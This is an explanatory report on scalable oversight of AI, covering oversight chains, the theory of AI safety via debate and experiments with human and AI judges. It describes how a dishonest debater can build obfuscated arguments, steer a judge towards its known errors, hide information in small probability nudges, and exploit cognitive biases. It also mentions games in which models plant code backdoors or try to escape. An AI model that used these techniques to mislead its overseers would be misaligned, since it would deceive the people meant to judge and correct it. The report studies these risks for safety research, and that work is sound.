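To oversee a much stronger AI, a trusted model first oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the slightly stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next one. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole process works is the product of each step's chance of success.

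Suppose overseeing is easier than evading, so that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. Suppose the final system is also 800 points more capable than the first trusted model, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. In a single step, the Guard is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. Adding one model in between creates two even contests, and the Guard wins both 25% of the time. Four steps raise the overall success rate to 33%, because the Guard now wins each contest about 76% of the time. A fifth step lowers the rate slightly, because the extra chance to fail outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps between models. Without the initial advantage, a single step is best and succeeds only 1% of the time, so a longer chain helps only if overseeing is easier than evading.

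Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against one another and fitted the ratings to the results. They measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. A 400-point lead there means winning about 91% of comparisons. For a gap of that size, they estimated how often the best possible chain would succeed:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
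|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two AIs argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right half of the time, so debate's much better figure is not directly comparable with the others. As the gap grows, the estimates generally fall, with debate levelling off near 50%. The games also differ in who gains more from greater ability. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models were better at producing backdoors that worked, though their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

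These estimates are a poor guide to the chance of controlling a future system. The researchers told models to behave deceptively instead of training them to, and they calculated the results for whole chains from single contests without running any chains. They also assumed the steps were independent, although the overseers in a chain may share blind spots.

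## What the theory of debate proves and what it assumes

A critic that works alone can invent flaws, so its claims need checking, and debate gives an opponent an incentive to check them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, whose verdict sets their reward. Theorists have since proved several results about when the honest debater should win. Each proof depends on assumptions about the debaters, the judge and the kind of question, and a developer who relied on debate would need those assumptions to hold at least roughly.

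### The debate game

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides who said the most true and useful things.

One debater's gain is the other's loss. After training, developers can skip the debate and just use the answer from step 2.

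Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. It follows a single line of objections and replies, whereas a complete answer would compare every destination on every point. Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii halfway through, because she has then admitted that Bob's objection to Alaska was good.

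Debate relies on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. If so, each debater does best by being honest, because the other would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues regard whether this holds for human judges as an empirical question, so their proofs use an algorithm as the judge instead.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

Suppose the judge is an algorithm that never makes mistakes but has limited time. On its own, it can answer only questions that it can solve quickly. Debate lets it answer harder ones by extending Leike's formula for the planner and the critic, with one more term for each further statement:

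∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ ∀x₄ … φ(question, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …)

Irving and colleagues proved that a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially in the same way, even if solving it would take astronomically long. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A judge who knows only the rules can learn which side should win by watching two perfect players finish the game.

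For example, suppose Alice reports the result of a million-step computation, Bob thinks it is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one step.

1. Alice states what was in the computer's memory after step 500,000.
2. Bob says which half contains a mistake.
3. Alice states what was in memory at the middle of that half, Bob chooses again, and so on.

Each round halves the disputed stretch, so about 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and the judge checks that step. If Alice's result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake in every round, so Bob can keep choosing a half with a mistake until he reaches a step that the judge will reject. If her result is right, she can answer truthfully throughout, and Bob ends up disputing a correct step.

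The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the debate that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. The paper proves that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. If a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. That is 23 bits for a million gates, and doubling the size of the circuit adds one more.

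If real debates were like this, the judge's time would hardly limit what developers could supervise. But the result measures only how much the judge reads, not how hard each bit is for a person to assess or how much work the debaters must do to direct the judge to the right bits.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the million-step example, Bob always knew which half was wrong because he could run the computation himself. For many problems in PSPACE, that is infeasible. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below some limit. The debaters can keep halving the range until the judge has to check only a single number. But for a limit with 200 binary digits, the fastest counting method Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10³⁰ steps. Even if Bob were sure that Alice's total was wrong, he might not know which half she had miscounted.

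Training also only approximates perfect play. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters near the best strategy would be nearly honest, but they had no solid argument for this. They also worried that training could cycle between honesty and lying. Both debaters might become honest and, with no lies to practise on, lose the ability to expose them. A debater that started lying again could then win.

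In the physics debates that Barnes ran at OpenAI, dishonest debaters deliberately used obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* that these arguments are too long for anyone to find the flaw by checking steps at random.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them false. Bob, one of the two debaters, knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step is to blame, because each looks 99% likely to be right. If he challenges one at random, the judge will find nothing wrong with it 99 times out of 100. The judge would have to check 50 steps to have an even chance of finding the flaw. If all 100 steps are sound and Bob is lying, he can still insist that there is a mistake somewhere and that he can't tell where. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument and two debaters who disagree about how likely it is to contain a flaw.

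Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct such arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. She asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false: if A is true, then "if A, then F" is false because F is false, and otherwise A itself is false. She can then defend each of the two in the same way, using another uncertain statement. Each round doubles the number of claims but leaves exactly one false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and finding the false one requires settling questions that Alice chose because they were hard to settle.

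Honest debaters also have trouble, because an expert often believes something from long experience and may have to invent a step-by-step argument to convince a layperson. In Barnes and Christiano's examples, even a partly worked-out honest argument had 20 or 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to ask of a judge.

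They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't overturn it. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. All the protocols theorists have designed since require one kind or the other.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prevent obfuscation by making the debaters write everything down. In the simplest version:

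1. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

Each step has to be something that a person could judge directly. To make a hard claim, such as that a huge number has no factor below some value, Alice has to write out the support for it, down to steps that Bob can check one by one. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest side can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

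Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version of debate for judgements on which people disagree. One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because she thinks its method is flawed, and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would agree. If Bob challenges her, developers ask the raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction.

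Small errors in these predictions can add up, so the guarantee depends on a number K. If the chance of a "yes" on each human judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of a "yes" on the whole question shifts by less than K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², so the method saves work only when K is far below the square root of the number of steps, which is 1,000 for a million-step argument. In the worst case, K is as large as the number of steps.

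A fixed number of judgements can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling a challenge would take about 20 million samples of human opinion even if K were 1. Theorists rarely try to make such constants small, so this figure doesn't predict how many samples would be needed in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove that the number would be moderate either.

The main drawback is that somebody must be able to write the argument out. A coding model trained this way would have to document why every part of its program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The method can't help when a model knows something that has no reasonably short explanation in terms people understand, which was the case that worried Barnes and Christiano most.

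### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to short debates but gives Bob an easier job. He only has to say how likely each part is to be right, instead of finding the flaw.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice splits her claim into a few sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination.
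3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on that sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice earns a first reward for agreeing with Bob's initial estimate. After that, she earns reward by being right about the direction of his errors. At first she can do this only when his estimates for the parts don't match his earlier estimate for the whole. In the last round, the human verdict shows whether he was right.

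To see why this helps, suppose that Alice could present all 100 steps of the obfuscated argument at once. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each is 99% likely to be true. Alice doesn't know which step is false either. If she picks one at random and says that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing from his uncertainty. Bob has rejected the argument without finding the false step.

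But Bob could cast the same vague doubt on a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim about a drug is true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead needs all 100 steps to be right, a 1% chance of error in each can make it certain to be wrong, as in the obfuscated argument, so ρ is 100.

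The theorem has two parts. If Alice can find a stable way to split the problem and can answer every question this leads to, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by being honest, whatever Bob does, where d is the number of levels. If she often gives wrong answers, some version of Bob can hold her average reward below this without using much more computing power than she does. Developers could therefore tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked, without knowing any of the answers.

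However, Alice loses with true arguments if they are too delicate, because the rules can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This is the same preference for false rejections that Leike recommended. Mathematical proofs are typically delicate, since one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use a proof checker for mathematical claims and keep debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

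Bob's work also grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims at each split. The proof's bound on his work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. Alice therefore couldn't present 100 steps at once and would have to split a long argument over several levels.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof builds him with a procedure that uses the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute, and ordinary training might not find him. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and only if Bob adapts to Alice's strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

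### Checking a part at random

The main theorem in an early version of the prover-estimator paper was wrong, because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error. They and Brown-Cohen also designed a simpler protocol for the same kind of question. As Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe it:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true.
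2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that depend on how the sub-claims combine, and Alice has to defend it in the same way.
4. After d levels, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

Bob only has to understand how the parts of Alice's argument fit together. He doesn't need to know which of her answers are false, or even estimate how likely each one is to be true.

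Suppose that a claim is true if at least 50 of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random has at least a 26% chance of finding an error. If she had said that exactly 50 papers supported it, a single error could overturn her claim, and a random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Bob would object that her argument was too sensitive to small errors, and she would lose.

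Each further level divides the guaranteed chance of catching a lie by ρ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that chance is 1 in 64, so developers would need to run about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of catching a lie. This is still far less work than checking all of the roughly 970,000 claims at the bottom of the tree. With ten levels, the guaranteed chance per debate falls to about one in a million.

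This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because following the protocol honestly is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also proved that no other rules could do much better. If each split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together must consult human judgement on the order of ρ^d times to find out whether the argument is sound. To be right 95% of the time in the three-level example, they would need at least 58 consultations. Some of these can be Bob's predictions of what people would say, so the consultations could use mostly computing power rather than people's time.

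The 23 bits needed for a million-gate circuit don't conflict with these much larger numbers, because the first result assumes that a debater can find the flaw and the second applies when nobody can. Together they give mixed support to the claim that moderate investment might be enough. Debate should take few resources for shallow arguments that rest on plenty of evidence. It will take many for deep or delicate arguments under any rules, unless researchers can assume more about human judgement than that people answer the questions put to them.

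### When the judge makes mistakes

The theory so far assumes that the final human judgement is either correct or varies at random around a known average, but real judges have biases. Irving and colleagues worried that people tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion. They suggested taking a majority vote among judges, choosing or training better judges, and avoiding questions that people can't judge reliably.

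A judge with a low error rate can still pick the wrong winner if a debater can steer the debate towards the judge's errors. Suppose the judge would wrongly accept ten particular false steps out of a million. If Alice knows which ones, she can base her argument for a false result on one of them and make every other step correct. The debate will then end at a step that the judge gets wrong, however well Bob plays.

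Stable arguments give some protection against a judge's mistakes, because a false conclusion then needs many false sub-claims. In the example of the 99 papers, a judge who could be fooled about three of Alice's 17 false claims would still catch her about a fifth of the time. This protection shrinks as the argument gets deeper. With three levels, there may be only a 1.6% chance that Bob's random choices lead to a false claim. A judge who can be fooled about 2% of claims might therefore miss every lie, if all the lies are among that 2%.

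In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could tolerate a judge who is wrong about some limited set of questions. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's errors can also multiply during learning. In its model, debaters face a series of questions and see only the judge's verdict on each debate, never the true answer. For every number m above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes m mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of m × k mistakes if the judge gets k debates wrong.

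In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, k wrong answers lead to about k mistakes plus a term that matters less over time. Debate can be much more sensitive to wrong answers. If m is 20 and the judge gets 1% of debates wrong, the model might get about 20% of questions wrong, and more training wouldn't necessarily help. The problems that show this are specially constructed, so typical tasks may not behave this way, but they rule out a general theorem that a debater's error rate will eventually fall to the judge's.

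### Checking an answer and learning to find it

Lechner and colleagues point out a more basic gap. Most of the theory concerns whether a judge can check an answer, and it assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will respond to every argument. In practice, they have to learn this during training. Training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists, just as someone who can check a solution to a logic puzzle may not be able to solve it.

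They even found problems on which debaters who oppose each other can't learn the right answers at all, while debaters who cooperate can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperative opponent raises objections to help the judge reach the truth, even if it loses. So the best rules for checking answers may not be the best rules for learning them. But cooperation is safe only if both debaters are already trying to get the answer right. Irving and colleagues rejected rewarding both debaters for seeming honest because the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies.

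Lechner and colleagues also expect superhuman AI's advantage to come less from computing power than from having learned facts about the world that people don't know. If so, the distinction between problems that are easy and hard to compute, on which most of the theorems depend, may not be the one that matters most for oversight.

### Steering the judge with accurate statements

Even when the verdict is correct, a debater may be able to pursue another aim. There are often several ways to win, and the debater can choose the true statements, framing and order that best serve that aim. For example, an AI that correctly argues for one medical treatment might pick evidence that also makes the judge trust a particular company.

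*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this in the doubly-efficient protocol, where Alice has to report a probability for each step. Because the judge tolerates small inaccuracies, she can nudge her reports slightly up or down without affecting who wins, and use the nudges to convey information about something the judge never asked about. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the size of the nudge, so if she halves the nudge, she needs four times as many rounds to convey as much.

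By this report's definition, the reinforcement would still be accurate, because steering the judge earns no extra reward. But steering doesn't lose any reward either, so training wouldn't discourage a model that had some other reason to do it. Holland and colleagues propose having the cross-examiner look for discrepancies that persist over several rounds. This leaves less room for nudges, but it gives the judge more work and deals only with this way of passing on information.

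### The assumptions of a debate-based safety case

The safety case that Marie Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI sketched in 2025, for an AI researcher in an offline data centre, shows what a developer would need besides a theorem. It depends on four claims:

1. **The system has become good at debate.** Training has to get close to the best strategy, and the system must not have avoided strategies that would have scored well.
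2. **A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.** This is the claim that the proofs address. To use them, a developer would have to show that the system's arguments are either fully written out or stable, and that the judge's errors aren't ones it can exploit.
3. **The system won't become much less honest once it is in use.** The sketch relies on continued training for this.
4. **The setting can tolerate some errors.** The prover-estimator guarantee allows wrong answers to a small share of questions, and random checks will miss some lies.

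Brown-Cohen and colleagues see their protocol as a contribution to the theoretical part of such a case and say that many gaps remain. They single out systematic errors in human judgement and the possibility that debaters hide information in their sub-claims. It is also unknown whether real arguments are stable enough. Researchers could start to find out by measuring how often a conclusion changes when they alter a few of its supporting claims.

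## Whether judges reach the truth after a debate

The proofs are about skilled debaters and a judge whose mistakes follow simple rules, but experiments can show how real judges behave. In the simplest experiments, researchers prompt two models to argue, without training them to win, then show the debate to a person or a weaker model and count how often that judge picks the right answer. These experiments don't test debate as a training method, but a judge who can't find the truth in them is unlikely to give accurate rewards in training.

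### What debate has to beat

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Julian Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and replies to the judge's questions without an opponent. Researchers normally make it argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believes it will be right 50% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people acted as consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent would have had a reason to point this out.

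Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably easy to beat when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. A model in ordinary use gives the answer it prefers, which may be right far more often. Some experiments therefore use open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to defend. Having the judge answer alone is also a useful comparison, because judges who do better with debate than with consultancy may still do no better than they would without help.

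### When the judge can't see the evidence

Early experiments used reading-comprehension questions about long passages. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for opposing answers, and found that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues hid the passage from the judges, who were more accurate after debate than after consultancy when skilled people did the arguing, but not when GPT-4 did.

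AI debaters did better in a similar experiment a few months later. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't, but a tool confirmed whether each quotation really came from it. These were the results:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
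|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

For the AI judge, debate recovered about 62% of the gap between guessing and reading the story, and consultancy about 13%.

Khan and colleagues also generated several versions of each argument, used another model to predict which would be most persuasive, and kept that one. More persuasive arguments made the judge less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debate, because in debate persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the opponent. This is encouraging for debate, since training on a judge's verdicts would also favour persuasive arguments.

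But when the story is hidden from the judge, debate can sometimes help just by revealing a quotation that settles the question. Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge has all the material but is less capable than the debaters. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets, which covered subjects including mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. When the judge couldn't see the source article, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, though it was worse than letting the judge read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate was at best slightly better than having the judge answer alone.

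Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to argue for. In open consultancy, the judge was as likely to believe the consultant when its choice was wrong as when it was right, so the judge's approval was no evidence that the answer was correct. When an opponent argued against the AI, the judge was much better at spotting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the results understated debate's potential, because developers train models mostly to answer questions and not to judge arguments.

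### A critic that is better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, and another copy, the critic, decided whether to agree with it. Both then argued their case, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

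They scored judges by macro-F1. F1 combines the share of answers a judge labels "correct" that are correct with the share of correct answers the judge finds. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for incorrect answers, which penalises a judge who agrees with everything. If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

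The table gives the change in percentage points from consultancy to debate. The accuracy figures come from a later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?* The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Task | Debater / judge | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Judge checked (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
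| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +10.9 | 100% → 100% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +10.8 | 88% → 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +7.6 | 99% → 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | +1.3 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +0.6 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairings and made no significant difference to the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points of macro-F1, because the judge did better under consultancy. Where debate helped, F1 rose by 21 to 25 points for incorrect solutions but only 4 to 7 points for correct ones. Improvement on incorrect solutions is more valuable for a reward, because a model can exploit a judge that accepts wrong answers.

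Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic.

Their results are also consistent with Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation, since the strong model in every pairing was better at recognising correct solutions than at producing them. This didn't guarantee that debate would help, because the judge could sometimes recognise correct solutions as well as the strong model could.

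It is hard to tell from five pairings whether both conditions matter, because the conditions always held or failed together and the pairings that improved were also the most capable. There is also some doubt about the second condition, because after the debates that helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, as it would be if the judge adopted the critic's verdict. In their later post, Elasky and colleagues say the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, although the critic's mistakes were probably on harder problems. If the judge mostly copies the critic, a developer could get a similar reward by using the critic's verdict directly, and a deceptive critic could probably mislead the judge.

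Rebuttals didn't help the judge. In 94–99% of cases, a judge who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as one who saw the full debate. Adding a second consultant didn't close the gap on code, so the benefit came from an independent check and not just from more computation. A single critique takes less computation than a full debate, which helps the case for moderate investment, but without rebuttals debate is no different from using an AI critic. Rebuttals may still be useful in training, where a critic might otherwise learn to invent flaws.

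One reader, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, said the method sounded like "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, since the critic was free to agree. The reader also pointed out that macro-F1 can give a judge a higher score merely for accepting and rejecting answers in more equal numbers. Elasky and colleagues responded by calculating Rad and colleagues' measure J, which is zero for a judge that guesses, and still found gains. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, J rose by about 0.29.

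The post also adds three pairings on mathematics, and debate beat consultancy on two of them. In one of those two, the gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, but it had 0.750 when it saw the solution with no further argument, so debate came out ahead only because consultancy had made the judge worse.

### People improve where models often don't

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tests whether debate can correct a judge who starts with a mistaken belief. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In a pair about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned the flights and so held back an existing market, while the false one was that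 it funded research and then decided they weren't viable.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence before and after reading the debate. About half the judges in each condition started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

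The study collected 507 human judgements across five conditions. In the main result, the accuracy of the 92 people who each judged one debate alone rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people who took part in a consultancy, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than after debate.

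*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives further evidence that people need an opposing debater to help them judge an AI's claims. When a single AI argued with people who had little confidence in their answers, it was as persuasive for false claims as for true ones.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but final accuracy is only 57.6%. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this isn't clearly better than chance. The debate group also started well below 50%, which left it more room to improve than the consultancy group had. People who began with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the wrong statement.

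The results for AI judges were mixed. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. These judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did.

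Carro and colleagues created AI judges with mistaken beliefs by instructing models to hold them. Debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the beliefs it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when those beliefs were true and fell from 13% to 8% when they were false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50% to 60% under the same kind of instructions. These results are weak evidence about how models revise their own beliefs, because a judge told to take a certain view may just be following instructions.

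### Using several judges

If judges make different mistakes, a majority vote can be more accurate than one judge. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach the right majority verdict about 65% of the time. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting their human judges into groups of three after the experiment. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% before and 65.3% after.

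Discussion didn't further improve human judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after they talked it over, though their confidence rose again. Among AI judges, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 required to reach a consensus fell from 49% to 44% accuracy. Copies in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and did so more often when the minority was right. Panels of seven made up of different models with assigned personas improved from 58% to 64% through discussion. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) also found that discussion between small AI judges lowered accuracy in every set-up they tried, even though the judges had a reference answer.

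These results suggest that a developer should collect independent verdicts and count them. That would reduce random errors but do little to correct a bias that most judges share.

### Arguments that exploit human biases

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four ways to exploit judges' cognitive biases: padding an argument with extra words, using technical jargon, reasoning fallaciously, and repeatedly returning to facts from the opening statement. They generated debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used one of the four techniques. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the story, and decided who was guilty.

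The techniques moved judges towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each technique seemed to help by a similar amount, but the samples were too small to confirm an effect for any one of them. About 59% of the 297 people who read a manipulated debate sided with the debater using the technique. Among the 196 of them who gave a usable written explanation of their decision, 62% did.

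Only 30% of those people could say afterwards which side had used a biased argument. Those who could were less likely to have chosen that side than those who couldn't (48% compared with 63%), so teaching judges to recognise these techniques might help. But familiarity with a technique made no measurable difference to whether people followed it.

Judges were correct only about half of the time, both overall and in the 72 unmanipulated cases. They were much more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the first speaker. However, the speaking order was fixed for each story, and the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier than the other two.

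Two features of the design make the 8.6-point effect hard to apply to real debates. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if the technique persuaded at least one of six AI judges and turned none of them against it, so the average biased argument might have less effect. This is less of a weakness because training could select for persuasive arguments in much the same way. The more important problem is that they rewrote one side's argument but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the fallacy or object to the jargon, which is how debate is supposed to counter such tricks.

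### How the results fit together

These findings are less contradictory than their titles suggest, because a debate can improve a judge's accuracy and still reward manipulation. Carro and colleagues measured whether people were more accurate after a debate than before it, while Liu and colleagues measured whether style could shift a verdict within a debate.

Manipulation matters more when the truth has a smaller advantage to begin with. Suppose biased arguments always lower the honest side's win rate by 8.6 percentage points. If the honest side would otherwise win 88% of the time, as it did with Khan and colleagues' human judges, it still wins about 79% of the time. If it would otherwise win only 57.6% of the time, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, it wins 49% of the time, and lying wins slightly more often than honesty. The honest side could use the same techniques to regain its lead,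 but then training would reward both sides for manipulation.

Debate seems to favour the truth most when a debater can give the judge a decisive piece of information that the judge lacks and can trust. Khan and colleagues' verified quotations were information of this kind, as was an input that a critic found to make a program fail. In the detective debates, the judge also couldn't see the story, but both sides could cite true facts, and the judge had to decide what those facts implied. Many fuzzy tasks, such as judging a research plan, look more like the detective debates.

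It is less clear what will happen as debaters become more capable. Khan and colleagues found that persuasive skill helped judges reach the truth, and Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than earlier studies had suggested. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* raises the possibility that the truth's advantage over falsehood will shrink as AI becomes more persuasive. That study had no opposing debater, so its findings and those of the two debate studies could both be right.

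Most of these experiments assigned one debater to the right answer, so somebody always argued for it. Without assigned sides, two copies of a model that share a misconception may both be wrong, or a critic may agree with a flawed proposal. Elasky and colleagues allowed for this, but their critics and judges came from the same developer as the proposer, so all three may have had the same blind spots. Assigning sides can also make lying look harder than it is, because a model trained to be truthful may argue badly for a claim it knows is false.

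The debates were also very short. Carro and colleagues allowed each side 300 words in total, and Khan and colleagues allowed 450. That is too few for the long obfuscated arguments that defeated Barnes's honest debaters, or for the step-by-step narrowing of a dispute on which the proofs rely. These experiments therefore don't test whether debate can handle obfuscated arguments, its hardest known problem, or whether the protocols in the proofs would work. The debaters also hadn't learned from experience what a particular judge would accept, as they would during training.

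## What happens when models are trained to win debates

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, so the most relevant experiments are those that reward models for winning.

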